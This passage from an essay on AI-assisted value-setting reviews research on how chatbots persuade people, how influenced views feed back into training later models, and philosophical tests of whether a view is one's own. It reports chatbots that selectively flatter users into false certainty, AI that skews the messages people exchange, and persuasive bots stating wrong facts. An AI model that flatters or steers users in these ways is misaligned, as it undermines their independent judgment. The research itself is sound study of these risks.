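Participants in AI-assisted value-setting may have discussed the relevant issues with an AI weeks or years earlier, so an effect measured minutes after a conversation overstates the influence that remains when they take part. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after a month.

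In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from the 2026 project's three opinion experiments to rate the same statements again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution.

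The remaining 1.9 points is more than a steady rate of forgetting would leave. If 40% of the effect survived each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.13 after five months and to almost nothing after ten. This comparison is rough because the follow-ups used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

Effects on behaviour may not last as long. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 project, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave on average about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

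All these results come from short encounters in a study, while someone who has used an assistant for three years may have had hundreds of conversations with it. If each conversation left a small lasting shift in the same direction, the total could be large. But most of the effect may come from hearing an argument for the first time, in which case later conversations would add little. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question, and it is probably the most important one for estimating prior influence.

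### What shifts of this size could do to a vote

The voting experiments give a rough idea of how far prior influence could shift the vote in the invented assembly. Ideally, the comparison would be with how people would have voted without the conversation, but the closest available measure is how they said beforehand that they would vote. After the conversation, support was higher by 2.1 points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump, 5.0 for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. Among 1,000 members, the American shifts would amount to 14 to 21 votes and the Canadian shifts to 50 to 72. Only the shift towards Poilievre is large enough to account for the 61 votes that decided the result.

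Even that figure holds only if every member has just had such a conversation and every chatbot argued for the proposal. If only a third of the effect remained after a month, the 72 votes would fall to 24. That would probably not overturn a majority of 560 to 440, but it might overturn one of 510 to 490, because 11 changed votes would be enough.

Votes on AI rules may well be this close, especially where people have to choose between two reasonable aims, but organisers can require more than a bare majority. Under the group-aware consensus score used in 2023, a statement with equal support in the two groups needed about 85% in each to pass. A shift of a few points could still lift a statement above that threshold, but it couldn't turn an unpopular idea into a rule.

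A shared assistant also reduces the benefit of asking many people a factual question, even when the vote is not close. Suppose that without AI each member is equally likely to vote either way, and that the assistant pushes everyone towards "yes" on half of all questions and towards "no" on the other half. The table shows the gap between people who talked to a chatbot on one side and people who talked to a chatbot on the other, so the push in each direction is about half of each figure. With the 3.1-point American figure, the correlation between two members' votes would be about 0.001, and by the formula given earlier, the 1,000 members would count as roughly 520 independent people. With the 8.4-point Canadian figure, the correlation would be about 0.007 and they would count as roughly 120. So a push of about four points, too small to overturn the assembly's vote, would still remove most of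 the benefit.

### Ordinary use

Most people use AI assistants for help with things like a letter, a rash or a spreadsheet, and politics comes up occasionally. An estimate of prior influence therefore has to account for how many people use these systems, how often a relevant subject comes up, and whether the assistants lean in the same direction when it does.

#### How many people are exposed

Chatbot use has grown quickly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, cite national surveys from late summer 2024 in which 33% of American adults and 25% of Germans aged 16 and over said they had used a chatbot. ChatGPT now has more than a billion monthly users, so an organiser can no longer assume that most participants are new to chatbots.

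People who never use a chatbot are exposed to AI influence too. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that users ask chatbots to judge public political arguments, where everyone else reading the thread sees the answer.

Exposure probably matters more than persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how often people see it than in how much it persuades them each time. Their participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, which few people might do voluntarily on a political subject. An assistant that shifts a hundred million people's opinions by half a point could have a larger total effect than one that shifts opinions by 13 points in conversations hardly anyone wants to have.

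#### When the assistant has no instructions to persuade

An assistant can influence people without being prompted to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Potter and colleagues (2024) and Yousefi and Madsen as evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. Yousefi and Madsen specifically studied chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite Luettgau and colleagues (2026), who found that chatbots increased political knowledge about as effectively as searching the internet did. Some of what looks like influence is therefore people learning things, as in the case of the man who checked a chatbot's example with his pharmacist.

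The effects may be smaller in ordinary use. The persuasive chatbots filled their replies with claims for one side, while an assistant answering a neutral question may give several views or decline to take a side. The experiments also measured opinions on the subject of the conversation, and help with an unrelated task, such as a spreadsheet, is unlikely to change anyone's position on immigration.

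But ordinary use could also be more persuasive than these experiments suggest. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people one already knows can be unusually effective, so the AI might not outperform persuaders whom the audience trusts. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that someone has relied on for years. If it has been right about her tax return and her boiler, she may be less inclined to check what it tells her about AI policy.

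The direction of the influence also matters. In the experiments, the researchers set the position each chatbot argued for, but in ordinary use that position depends on how developers train the assistant and what users say to it. An assistant that mostly agreed with its users would push them in different directions, which might harden their opinions without changing the total vote. If several popular assistants leaned the same way on a question, their effects would add up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt public arguments by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

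#### Writing assistants, feeds and search

People can also absorb opinions from a tool that only helps them write. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. This is closer to everyday use than a debate is, because the tool suggests wording, which the writer may not think of as an argument. A participant who uses such a tool to write her statement could therefore change her view while writing it.

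Recommender systems and search engines can influence people without expressing any opinion, because they choose which posts and pages people see, most of which other people wrote. To measure this effect, researchers have to change the ranking for some users and compare them with others, so the chatbot experiments don't measure it. Tomašev and colleagues note that researchers have studied feedback loops in recommender systems that create echo chambers and amplify people's existing preferences. Many participants will have used feeds and search engines daily for a decade or more, so AI's total prior influence could be considerably larger than the chatbot results alone suggest.

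#### Whether it helps to know the source

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a test of AI-written messages about policy, which moved readers by 9.7 points on average. Readers who saw a label naming AI as the author moved about one point less than those who saw a label naming a human author, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the readers who saw the AI label, 95% believed it.

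People seem to resist persuasion by an AI when they think it has taken a side. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and for the view most economists hold, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. This resistance probably gives little protection in ordinary use, because people who think their assistant is neutral have no reason to discount its answers.

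### Whether the influence reaches people's values

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, but the organisers of AI-assisted value-setting often want to know what people value. People can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. Suppose a woman supports a rule that assistants must always answer medical questions. A chatbot tells her that many users misread the answers and harm themselves, and she changes her mind. She still wants people to be safe and well informed, but she no longer believes this rule would achieve that.

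Facts persuaded better than moral appeals, which suggests that much of the measured influence was of this kind. Chatbots may still affect values. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance; the title of that paper says that people defer to AI moral advice "but not blindly". Values may also change slowly, through years of small remarks about what is reasonable or kind, and an experiment built around a ten-minute conversation is poorly suited to detecting that.

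The distinction helps only a little in judging the assembly's vote. Members vote on a rule based on both what they value and what they believe the rule will do, so an assistant that influenced only their factual beliefs could still change the result. The distinction matters more to an organiser who asks about broad principles, such as whether honesty should come before kindness, because the answers depend less on facts. Those answers may be harder for a chatbot to change, though the experiments on policies and candidates did not test this.

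### Views about AI itself

Much of this evidence concerns subjects such as elections, public policy and charity, whereas participants in AI-assisted value-setting answer questions about AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch came closer to that subject in March 2024, when they surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about what matters to them when choosing an AI service. Respondents rated four features from 1 to 7: accuracy, measures against harmful content, efforts to reduce bias, and an aim to "highlight and encourage positive societal values".

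People who used AI more rated all four features as more important, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as political orientation and gender. The link was especially strong for the last feature, where each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI use was associated with a 0.21-point increase in importance. Someone who used AI very often would therefore rate that feature about 1.3 points higher than an otherwise similar person who never used AI. The corresponding difference for reducing bias was about 0.8 points.

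The item about positive values is the most relevant here because it concerns whether an AI service should promote a view of how society ought to be. If using AI makes people more willing to let AI promote values, a public of heavy users will tend to write rules that give assistants more influence over the next public consulted. But the survey cannot show that use had this effect, because participants answered only once, and people who already expected good things from AI may have started using it more. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge this limit, yet they write that direct experience with AI "fosters" a more nuanced understanding, a stronger claim than their data can support. They also asked people what they look for in a service, and someone may want a feature for herself without wanting a rule that requires it for everyone.

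In Germany, where 27% of respondents never used AI, heavy users gave clearly higher ratings than light users. In the United States, where only 11% never used it, the difference was much smaller. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that opinions become more uniform where AI is common. On this reading, Americans who rarely use AI, like the assembly member who has never opened a chatbot, have picked up their views from a society that uses it a lot. An organiser who compared users with non-users would then find almost no difference and might wrongly conclude that AI had no influence.

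The same result would appear if using AI had no effect on Americans' views, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. American opinion also isn't uniform on every question about AI. For example, users and non-users differed over job losses in Anthropic's Public Record survey.

One experiment gives limited evidence of how stable these views are. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* describes a study in which people rated answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* alongside a language model's imitations, without knowing which were which. They then gave their opinions on AI in public debate, learned which answers AI had written, and gave their opinions again. Over 90% did not change their opinions. The rest became more favourable to using AI in debates, but also saw a greater need to regulate it.

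This suggests that one surprising demonstration is not enough to change most people's opinions about AI. It doesn't show what would happen if an AI argued for a position on AI. In the 2026 experiments on UK policy, 48% of people who began by opposing a position supported it after an AI had argued for it. Opinions about AI may be equally easy to change. Or people may discount an assistant's opinion about its own rules, as they would a car dealer's opinion about consumer law.

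There seems to be no published experiment in which people discuss rules for assistants with an assistant and then vote on those rules. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give one group an ordinary assistant for six months, and another group the same assistant instructed not to take positions on AI policy. Both groups would then vote on the same proposals. Any difference between the two votes would be a direct estimate of how far the assistant's positions had changed the result.

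Outside researchers could run this study with a few thousand volunteers, but small effects would be hard to detect. They would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points on an evenly split question. The developers could run it most easily, because they already have the users and control how the assistants behave. But they have a stake in the result, so outsiders would need to be able to check the design and the data before anyone relied on it.

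## What happens when influenced views train the next model

The persuasion experiments measured how a conversation with an AI changes a person's opinion. In AI-assisted value-setting the effect can go further, because the developer uses people's answers to shape the next model, which then talks to the public before the next consultation. An assistant that shifted opinion before the first consultation can therefore influence the second in two ways, through what people still believe because of it and through the successor their answers helped train. Over many rounds, this influence could fade, level off or come to dominate.

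### A small model of the loop

The following model is an invented illustration, like the assembly, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose that a score from 0 to 100 describes how cautious an assistant should be with risky requests, where 0 means that it refuses nothing and 100 that it refuses anything with a conceivable danger. Four numbers determine the outcome:

- *b* is the anchor, the part of people's views that comes from sources other than AI;
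- *d* is the developer's own setting, which the model would have if training ignored the public;
- *a* is the weight that people give the model, from 0 to 1;
- *c* is the weight that training gives the public, also from 0 to 1.

The public's view *p* and the next model's position *m* are then

*p* = (1 − *a*)*b* + *am*

*m* = (1 − *c*)*d* + *cp*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *p* = (1 − *a*)*b* + *a*(1 − *c*)*d* + *acp*. Collecting the terms in *p* and dividing by 1 − *ac* gives the view on which the public settles:

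*p* = [(1 − *a*)*b* + *a*(1 − *c*)*d*] / (1 − *ac*)

This is a weighted average of the anchor and the developer's setting. The developer's lasting share of the public's view is

*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)

Suppose that people would choose 60 without AI, and that the developer would choose 40.

| Weight people give the model (*a*) | Weight training gives the public (*c*) | Developer's lasting share | Public's view (*p*) | Model's position (*m*) |
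|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 11% | 57.8 | 48.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 | 43.3 |

When people give the model little weight, consulting them nearly halves the developer's share. The first model starts at 40 and lowers the public's answer to 56. Training on that answer moves the model up to 48, which reduces its effect on the public, so the public's answer rises to 57.6 and eventually to 57.8. In this case the loop undoes part of the original influence, which is a reason to consult people even if AI has already affected their views.

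The model and the public can match closely even when AI's influence is large. In the last row they are only 3.3 points apart, compared with 8.9 in the row above, even though AI has moved the public more than 13 points from where it would otherwise be. An auditor who compared the model with a survey would prefer the last row because the gap is smaller.

The public's decisions can also change *a*. If the invented assembly's rule letting an assistant argue with its users raised *a* from 0.2 to 0.4 while *c* stayed at 0.5, the developer's share would rise from 11% to 25%. That increase would apply to every question, including this one.

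### When the anchor moves too

So far the anchor has stayed at 60. In reality, people's other sources, such as their friends, newspapers and teachers, also respond to public opinion, which AI has helped to shape. Suppose the anchor moves a tenth of the way towards *p* after each round. If the developer's share is *s*, each round then multiplies the gap between the anchor and the developer's setting by 1 − 0.1*s*.

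For any *a* above 0 and any *c* below 1, the anchor, the public and the model all end at 40, but the time this takes varies widely. The gap halves in about ten rounds with a share of 67% and in about 62 with a share of 11%. If *a* is 0.2 and training gives the public 99% of the weight, halving the gap takes almost 2,800 rounds. Each round consists of a consultation and a new model, so convergence that slow would hardly matter in practice.

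If training gives the public all of the weight, the public isn't pulled towards 40, but it also doesn't return to 60 after an accident. With *a* at 0.2, a single faulty model ten points below the public would leave the public permanently lower by about a quarter of a point. Many such accidents in the same direction would add up.

The result changes if people keep learning from something that does not depend on AI, such as the consequences of a reckless answer or a needless refusal. Suppose this experience moves the anchor a tenth of the way back towards 60 each round, and *c* is 0.5. The public then settles at 56 if *a* is 0.2 and at 44 if *a* is 0.8. Influence stays bounded only while people keep learning from something outside the loop, and even then their views can settle far from where they would have been without AI.

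### Assistants and users who change each other

Tomašev and colleagues simulate a more detailed version of this process, in which each of 1,000 users has a personal assistant. A user's values move towards those of neighbours, towards the assistant's picture of the user's values, and towards the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. The assistant keeps updating its picture, but the picture is always slightly out of date, which slows the user's adaptation. When conditions change steadily, the paper's formula and default settings imply that a user with an assistant lags twice as far behind the best values as a user without one.

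One extension adds a fixed set of developer-defined values that influences every assistant. If users do not influence each other, the developer's lasting share follows the same formula as in the small model. At the default settings, the assistant has two-thirds of the weight in forming a user's values and the environment has one-third. If the developer's values influence the assistant as strongly as the user's do, the developer's share is one half. These settings are simulation choices, not estimates of how people behave.

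This pull also brings opposed groups closer together. In the extension, two groups whose conditions favour values of +1 and −1 end up at +0.5 and −0.5 with the same settings, and at +0.25 and −0.25 if they also influence each other at the default strength. The 2023 exercise selected statements by how well they did in both opinion groups. In a process like that, more statements will pass if AI has already drawn the groups together, and the score will be the same as if the groups had come to agree by themselves.

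In another extension, assistants filter what users learn about their conditions, which can weaken the outside source as well. If half of that information reflects the assistant's picture instead of the world, the assistant's weight rises from two-thirds to five-sixths. As the proportion approaches 100%, the user's lag grows without limit.

Tomašev and colleagues also let the environment adapt to the population, since people build the institutions to which they later adapt. Conditions then change more slowly than they would from outside events alone. If institutions respond to people as fast as people respond to their conditions, the rate of change is half the external rate without assistants and a third with them. They call this effect "double stagnation". It resembles anchor drift, except that outside events keep occurring, so change slows but doesn't stop.

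All of this assumes that people's values should adapt to their environment. Tomašev and colleagues concede that conditions can also drift in a harmful direction, for example towards weaker protection of human rights, and that an assistant that still follows a user's older values might then protect those values.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the small model, people always give their anchor the same weight, but *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how outside information can lose its influence even though it stays accurate and keeps arriving. This can lead to lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values is dominant and hard to reverse.

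In their model, a group estimates an unknown quantity, such as how often a medicine causes harm. At each step, everyone takes a new measurement with random error that is independent of everyone else's. A belief consists of an estimate and its precision, which is the reciprocal of the estimate's variance and measures how certain the person is. To combine two independent estimates correctly, a person averages them, weighting each by its precision, and adds the two precisions to get the precision of the combined estimate.

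The people in the model apply this rule to a source that is not independent. A woman reports her belief to an AI, which combines it with everyone else's and sends back the result. She treats the result as new evidence, but it already includes her own report, so she counts that report twice. She then reports her inflated confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone.

A table of numbers, the trust matrix *W*, records how much of each member's stated precision every other member accepts. An entry of 0 means that one member ignores another, and an entry of 1 means full acceptance. In the case of one AI and *N* − 1 people, the AI gives each person's report the weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report the weight λ₂. All other entries are 0, because people do not talk to one another. If **r** lists the precision that members have from their own measurements and **q** lists their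 total precision, then

**q**(*t* + 1) = **r**(*t* + 1) + *W***q**(*t*)

Old evidence fades if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With *N* = 101, there are 100 people. If each reports one unit of precision, the AI accepts 100λ₁ units in total, and each person accepts 100λ₁λ₂ units back. When λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1, this is one unit, so old evidence returns at full size. At 0.09, it returns as 0.81 units and fades over successive trips. At 0.11, it returns as 1.21 units, which becomes 6.7 after ten trips. Above the threshold, old evidence keeps multiplying while the precision people gain from their own measurements grows at a steady rate, so those measurements soon make up almost none of the total.

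Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 at or below the threshold and probability 0 above it. (As printed, the theorem refers to the averages of people's private measurements, which always converge on the truth, but the proof concerns their combined beliefs.) In all 15 numerical runs slightly above the threshold, the group settled on a wrong value.

Under the theorem, the final value can still be close to correct. With both weights at 0.11, the equations put about 61% of the final weight on the first ten measurements, however many follow. But those measurements come from 100 people whose errors mostly cancel, so the group's final error is typically about 3% as large as the error in a single measurement. If the first ten measurements were instead ten points too high for everyone, perhaps because everyone had relied on the same mistaken source, the group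 would stay about six points too high forever. Below the threshold, later measurements would eventually correct this error.

### Evidence from simulated and real users

Qiu and colleagues also tested the idea on 100 people simulated by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. They began with opinions on one of four subjects from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority, played by the same model, which could see the group's opinions, and then they restated their own. On all four subjects the group's opinions converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

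The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert, limited each opinion to fewer than ten words, and told the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance" instead of calling the matter complex. The simulated people received no new evidence during the run, whereas people in the mathematical model keep making measurements.

Language models may also converge because of their own biases. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites a benchmark, built from human discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which groups of role-playing models converged more than human groups did. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) treats opinion changes in such groups as a mixture of influence from other speakers and bias in the model itself. To separate influence from bias in the lock-in simulation,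 researchers would need to compare it with runs that had no authority.

The real-user evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with OpenAI's models through a separate website. Qiu and colleagues removed messages that looked automated, extracted the concepts that people mentioned or implied, and arranged them in a tree. They then selected the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main diversity measure depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in the tree. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

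If the loop reduces diversity, the measure should fall over time. Among these value-related concepts, it fell for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5 users. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups.

They also checked whether diversity began to fall faster when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on that date would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine, though alternative measures gave weaker results for one of the three. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six estimates were in the direction of lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate on the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

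Qiu and colleagues regard this as early evidence and are not yet certain why the drops occur. A new version might, for example, change which tasks people bring to the site without changing anyone's opinions. The measure also records which concepts come up, not what people think of them. Two people arguing opposite sides of the abortion debate would mention much the same concepts, so this kind of diversity could fall while disagreement stayed the same or grew.

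### How much depends on the assumptions

The lock-in theorem assumes that people treat the AI as an independent source. If a user knew exactly how much of an answer came from her own earlier reports, she could subtract that part and stop double counting it. But nobody has that information, and a general warning may not be enough to prevent the double counting.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in a single conversation. (Kleiman-Weiner is also an author of the lock-in paper, so the two research groups are connected.) A simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true and reasons perfectly from what a chatbot tells her. In some replies, the chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just expressed. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate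 of flattery and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were flattering, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that reported only true facts could still mislead the user by choosing which ones to mention. Telling the user that the chatbot might flatter her reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The simulation involves one user and no retraining, so it does not test the lock-in theorem, but it suggests that users who know in general terms that an AI repeats their views back to them may still fail to correct for it.

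People in the lock-in model also never talk to each other. Conversation might help, since friends can supply evidence that the AI lacks. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of information at the start, then repeatedly average the beliefs of the people around them with the output of an AI that trains on everyone's current beliefs. The paper compares the group's eventual consensus with the simple average of what people knew at the start.

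If the AI updates quickly, no substantial range of training weights reliably improves the consensus across different social networks. Members of a large, close-knit group mostly listen to each other, so their early information already counts for too much, and an AI that trains on the resulting views reinforces this. Giving a minority extra weight in training can help when the groups are moderately separated, but may backfire when they are highly separated. Slower updating makes reliable improvement possible. Separate AIs for particular communities or topics also improved learning, and replacing them with a single global AI worsened learning on at least one topic.

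The AI in this model has no position of its own, which corresponds to *c* = 1 in the small model. The group therefore settles on a mixture of what its members originally knew that gives some people too much weight, rather than drifting towards a developer's setting. A developer that deferred completely to the public could still produce this kind of distortion.

AI can also affect conversations between people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a biased AI that alters the messages people exchange, and finds that the bias grows as people form opinions together. The AI stays fixed in the model, so the bias can grow without retraining.

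The number of users is probably the most important assumption. If both weights stayed at 0.1 with a million users, (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ would be about 10,000, far above the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a discussion with five friends. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), the product is λ₂ for any number of users, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. It is unclear which version is closer to how developers train models, so the figure for 100 people shouldn't be extended to a billion.

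Qiu and colleagues extend the result to people who trust the AI to different degrees and whose trust changes slowly. It holds if the product of the two weights, summed over all users, stays above 1 by some margin. Lock-in would therefore still occur if a few users were sceptical, but a general loss of trust could prevent it.

### From facts to values

Like the jury theorem, the lock-in theorem concerns questions with a true answer. It therefore applies fairly directly to the factual beliefs behind a vote on AI rules, but less well to questions of value, where there may be no equivalent of taking a measurement. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population may converge on harmful beliefs about such questions, and give slavery and racism as examples, but their proof does not cover this case.

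Personal experience could play a role similar to measurement. A man who thinks an assistant should always be blunt may reconsider after it is blunt with him about a bereavement. Such experiences come from outside the loop, though people interpret them through ideas they have picked up, some from AI.

The small model only tracks positions, so it does not need a true value. But like the test of counterfactual independence, it does not distinguish persuasion by good reasons from pressure, so it can't show whether a change was for the worse. Less diversity isn't always bad, since almost everyone now rejects slavery and few would want more disagreement about it.

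Double counting is a problem even if questions about values have no correct answers. Suppose a first assembly narrowly approves a rule, and the next assistant tells its users that the public supports it. Some users come to support the rule for that reason, and a second assembly approves it by a larger margin. The developer might present the two votes as independent endorsements, but the second partly results from the first.

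## When an influence makes a view less one's own

A critic who tells any member of that second assembly, "You only believe that because of AI," needs to explain which causes discredit a view, since every view has causes, including the critic's. Few people give up a belief on learning that they got it from a teacher.

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. The memory produced the belief and is also evidence for it. The complaint in the paper's title is more worrying when the cause has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Philosophers call such a cause an irrelevant influence.

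### Cohen's choice of university

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements whose truth also depends on what the world is like. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, and going to Oxford was no evidence that it was sound.

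Cohen had the same worry about his politics. He grew up in a communist home in Montreal, and in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000) he imagines discovering an identical twin whom a politically moderate family had raised. Meeting this twin would shake his belief in equality, he writes, even if the twin had no argument he hadn't already heard. His reasoning has three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than another when you know you lack good reason to.
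2. You lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival view.
3. Many people can see that their upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold their view instead of the rival one.

It seems to follow that a great many religious and political beliefs are irrational. Cohen found this hard to accept and was unsure whether the argument was sound, but he couldn't easily say what was wrong with it.

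The beliefs he had in mind had survived reflection, and the believer could give grounds for them. Her upbringing explained only why she held one well-defended belief and not another. But he made an exception for someone raised to believe that the earth is round. That person would believe otherwise if raised by flat-earthers, but needn't worry, because the grounds for believing the earth is round are overwhelming.

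### When an origin is a reason to revise

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) reports that White doubts that the origin of a belief matters in itself. He thinks Cohen should instead be troubled by disagreement, because capable people at Harvard looked at the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. He is also suspicious of any demand that people show, on independent grounds, that their reasoning is reliable. Nobody could do this for all of their reasoning at once, so the demand leads to doubt about everything.

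Vavova treats disagreement and a suspicious origin as two kinds of evidence that one has made an error, and either can occur without the other. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole population, she argues, the absence of dissent would be no comfort. Similarly, a popular assistant that moved everyone in the same direction would leave no dissenters, but people could still have cause for concern about how they came to their views.

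She uses an invented experiment to explain when a view's origin is evidence of error. Volunteers watch a short video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and find the data convincing. They then learn by email that half of the videos contained hidden images that made people interpret the data that way. The volunteers can't reasonably reply that the data really were convincing and that they must therefore have seen videos without the images, because the images would have made the data seem convincing too. For each volunteer, there is a 50% chance that something distorted their judgment, so they should be less confident. The experimenter knows that someone could have primed her too, just as she could be adopted without knowing it, but she has no evidence that anyone did.

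Vavova's principle is that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief or on the arguments for it. Being mistaken includes having a false belief, being overconfident, being unreliable, and being inconsistent with one's own standards. The principle avoids White's worry about general doubt because it does not require people to prove first that they are reliable.

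Cohen considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers. He therefore had no independent reason to think the error was Harvard's, and Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident in his belief. If he had known that Harvard's leading professor was so charismatic that students copied his opinions, while Oxford's was dull, he could have kept his belief.

A persuasion experiment can put people in Cohen's position. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether a chatbot argues for or against a rule, and the chatbot persuades most participants whichever side it argues. A participant who learns this has no reason to think that the coin gave her the better argument. Outside the experiment, a coin toss doesn't determine what an assistant argues, so a user needs another reason to think that her assistant is, or isn't, a good guide.

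### A view about AI persuasion that came from an AI

The woman who spent a year discussing politics with an assistant came to think that assistants should challenge people who are wrong. Suppose she rereads the conversations and finds that the assistant suggested this idea to her.

The discovery alone does not count against her view, since she could have got the same idea from a friend. Under Vavova's principle, she should lose confidence only if she has an independent reason to think that the assistant misled her. One possible reason is that the assistant's developer might benefit if people welcomed arguments from its product. Another is that chatbots in the persuasion experiments often got facts wrong, and participants were bad at noticing. But unlike hers, those chatbots were instructed to persuade, so this evidence justifies only a modest loss of confidence.

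She also faces a difficulty that Cohen did not, because her view implies that the process that produced it was acceptable. She might reason that assistants ought to challenge people who are wrong, that she was wrong, and that the assistant therefore did what it should. But she would then be relying on the belief she is trying to check. To assess the assistant fairly, she has to set aside her opinion that AI persuasion is acceptable and ask whether this assistant was likely to be right on this subject.

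If a chatbot convinces a man of the opposite view, that chatbots should never try to convince anyone, he must disapprove of how he came to believe it. He could still be right, since a person can learn something true by improper means.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief makes a person worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. A person in this position has reason to look further. For example, before she votes, the woman might read the best case against argumentative assistants, written by someone with no stake in the matter.

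Her vote also depends on what she values, and it is less clear what it would mean to be mistaken about that. Cohen's critic Brian Barry gave an example in which two people agree about a play's good and bad points but differ on how good it is, because they weigh those points differently. Barry saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen answered that it depends on what each of them thinks explains the difference. If each thinks he has the better judgment, both can comfortably keep disagreeing, but if both admit that only their backgrounds explain the difference, it becomes odd for them to persist.

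Two members of the assembly might agree about what an argumentative assistant would do, but disagree about whether it is worse to stay mistaken or to have a machine pester them. If one of them learned from an assistant how to weigh the two, we may not be able to say that her answer is wrong, but we can still ask whether the preference is really hers.

### Three tests of whether a preference is one's own

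**Procedural independence** is Gerald Dworkin's test, which he developed in essays collected in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). People can reflect on what they want and either accept it or try to change it. For Dworkin, a preference that someone accepts in this way is her own only if nothing has subverted her ability to reflect, as hypnosis, subliminal messages and manipulation would. The content of the preference does not matter, so a monk who has thought clearly about a life of obedience can choose it and still pass.

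However, the test relies on a prior distinction between influences that subvert reflection and influences that improve it, which Dworkin recognised his account needed. Hypnosis and a logic course are easy to classify, but it is harder to classify a chatbot that answers every question truthfully and enthusiastically, always in favour of the same conclusion. People who already agree on which influences are acceptable can apply the test, but they have the least need for it.

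Under **the historical test** in John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), a preference is a person's own if, on attending to how she came to have it, she would accept that process rather than resist it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may be inhibiting it. In his later work, Christman asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the preference once she understood its history. In practice, one can apply the test by showing her how the view came about and checking whether she still regards it as hers.

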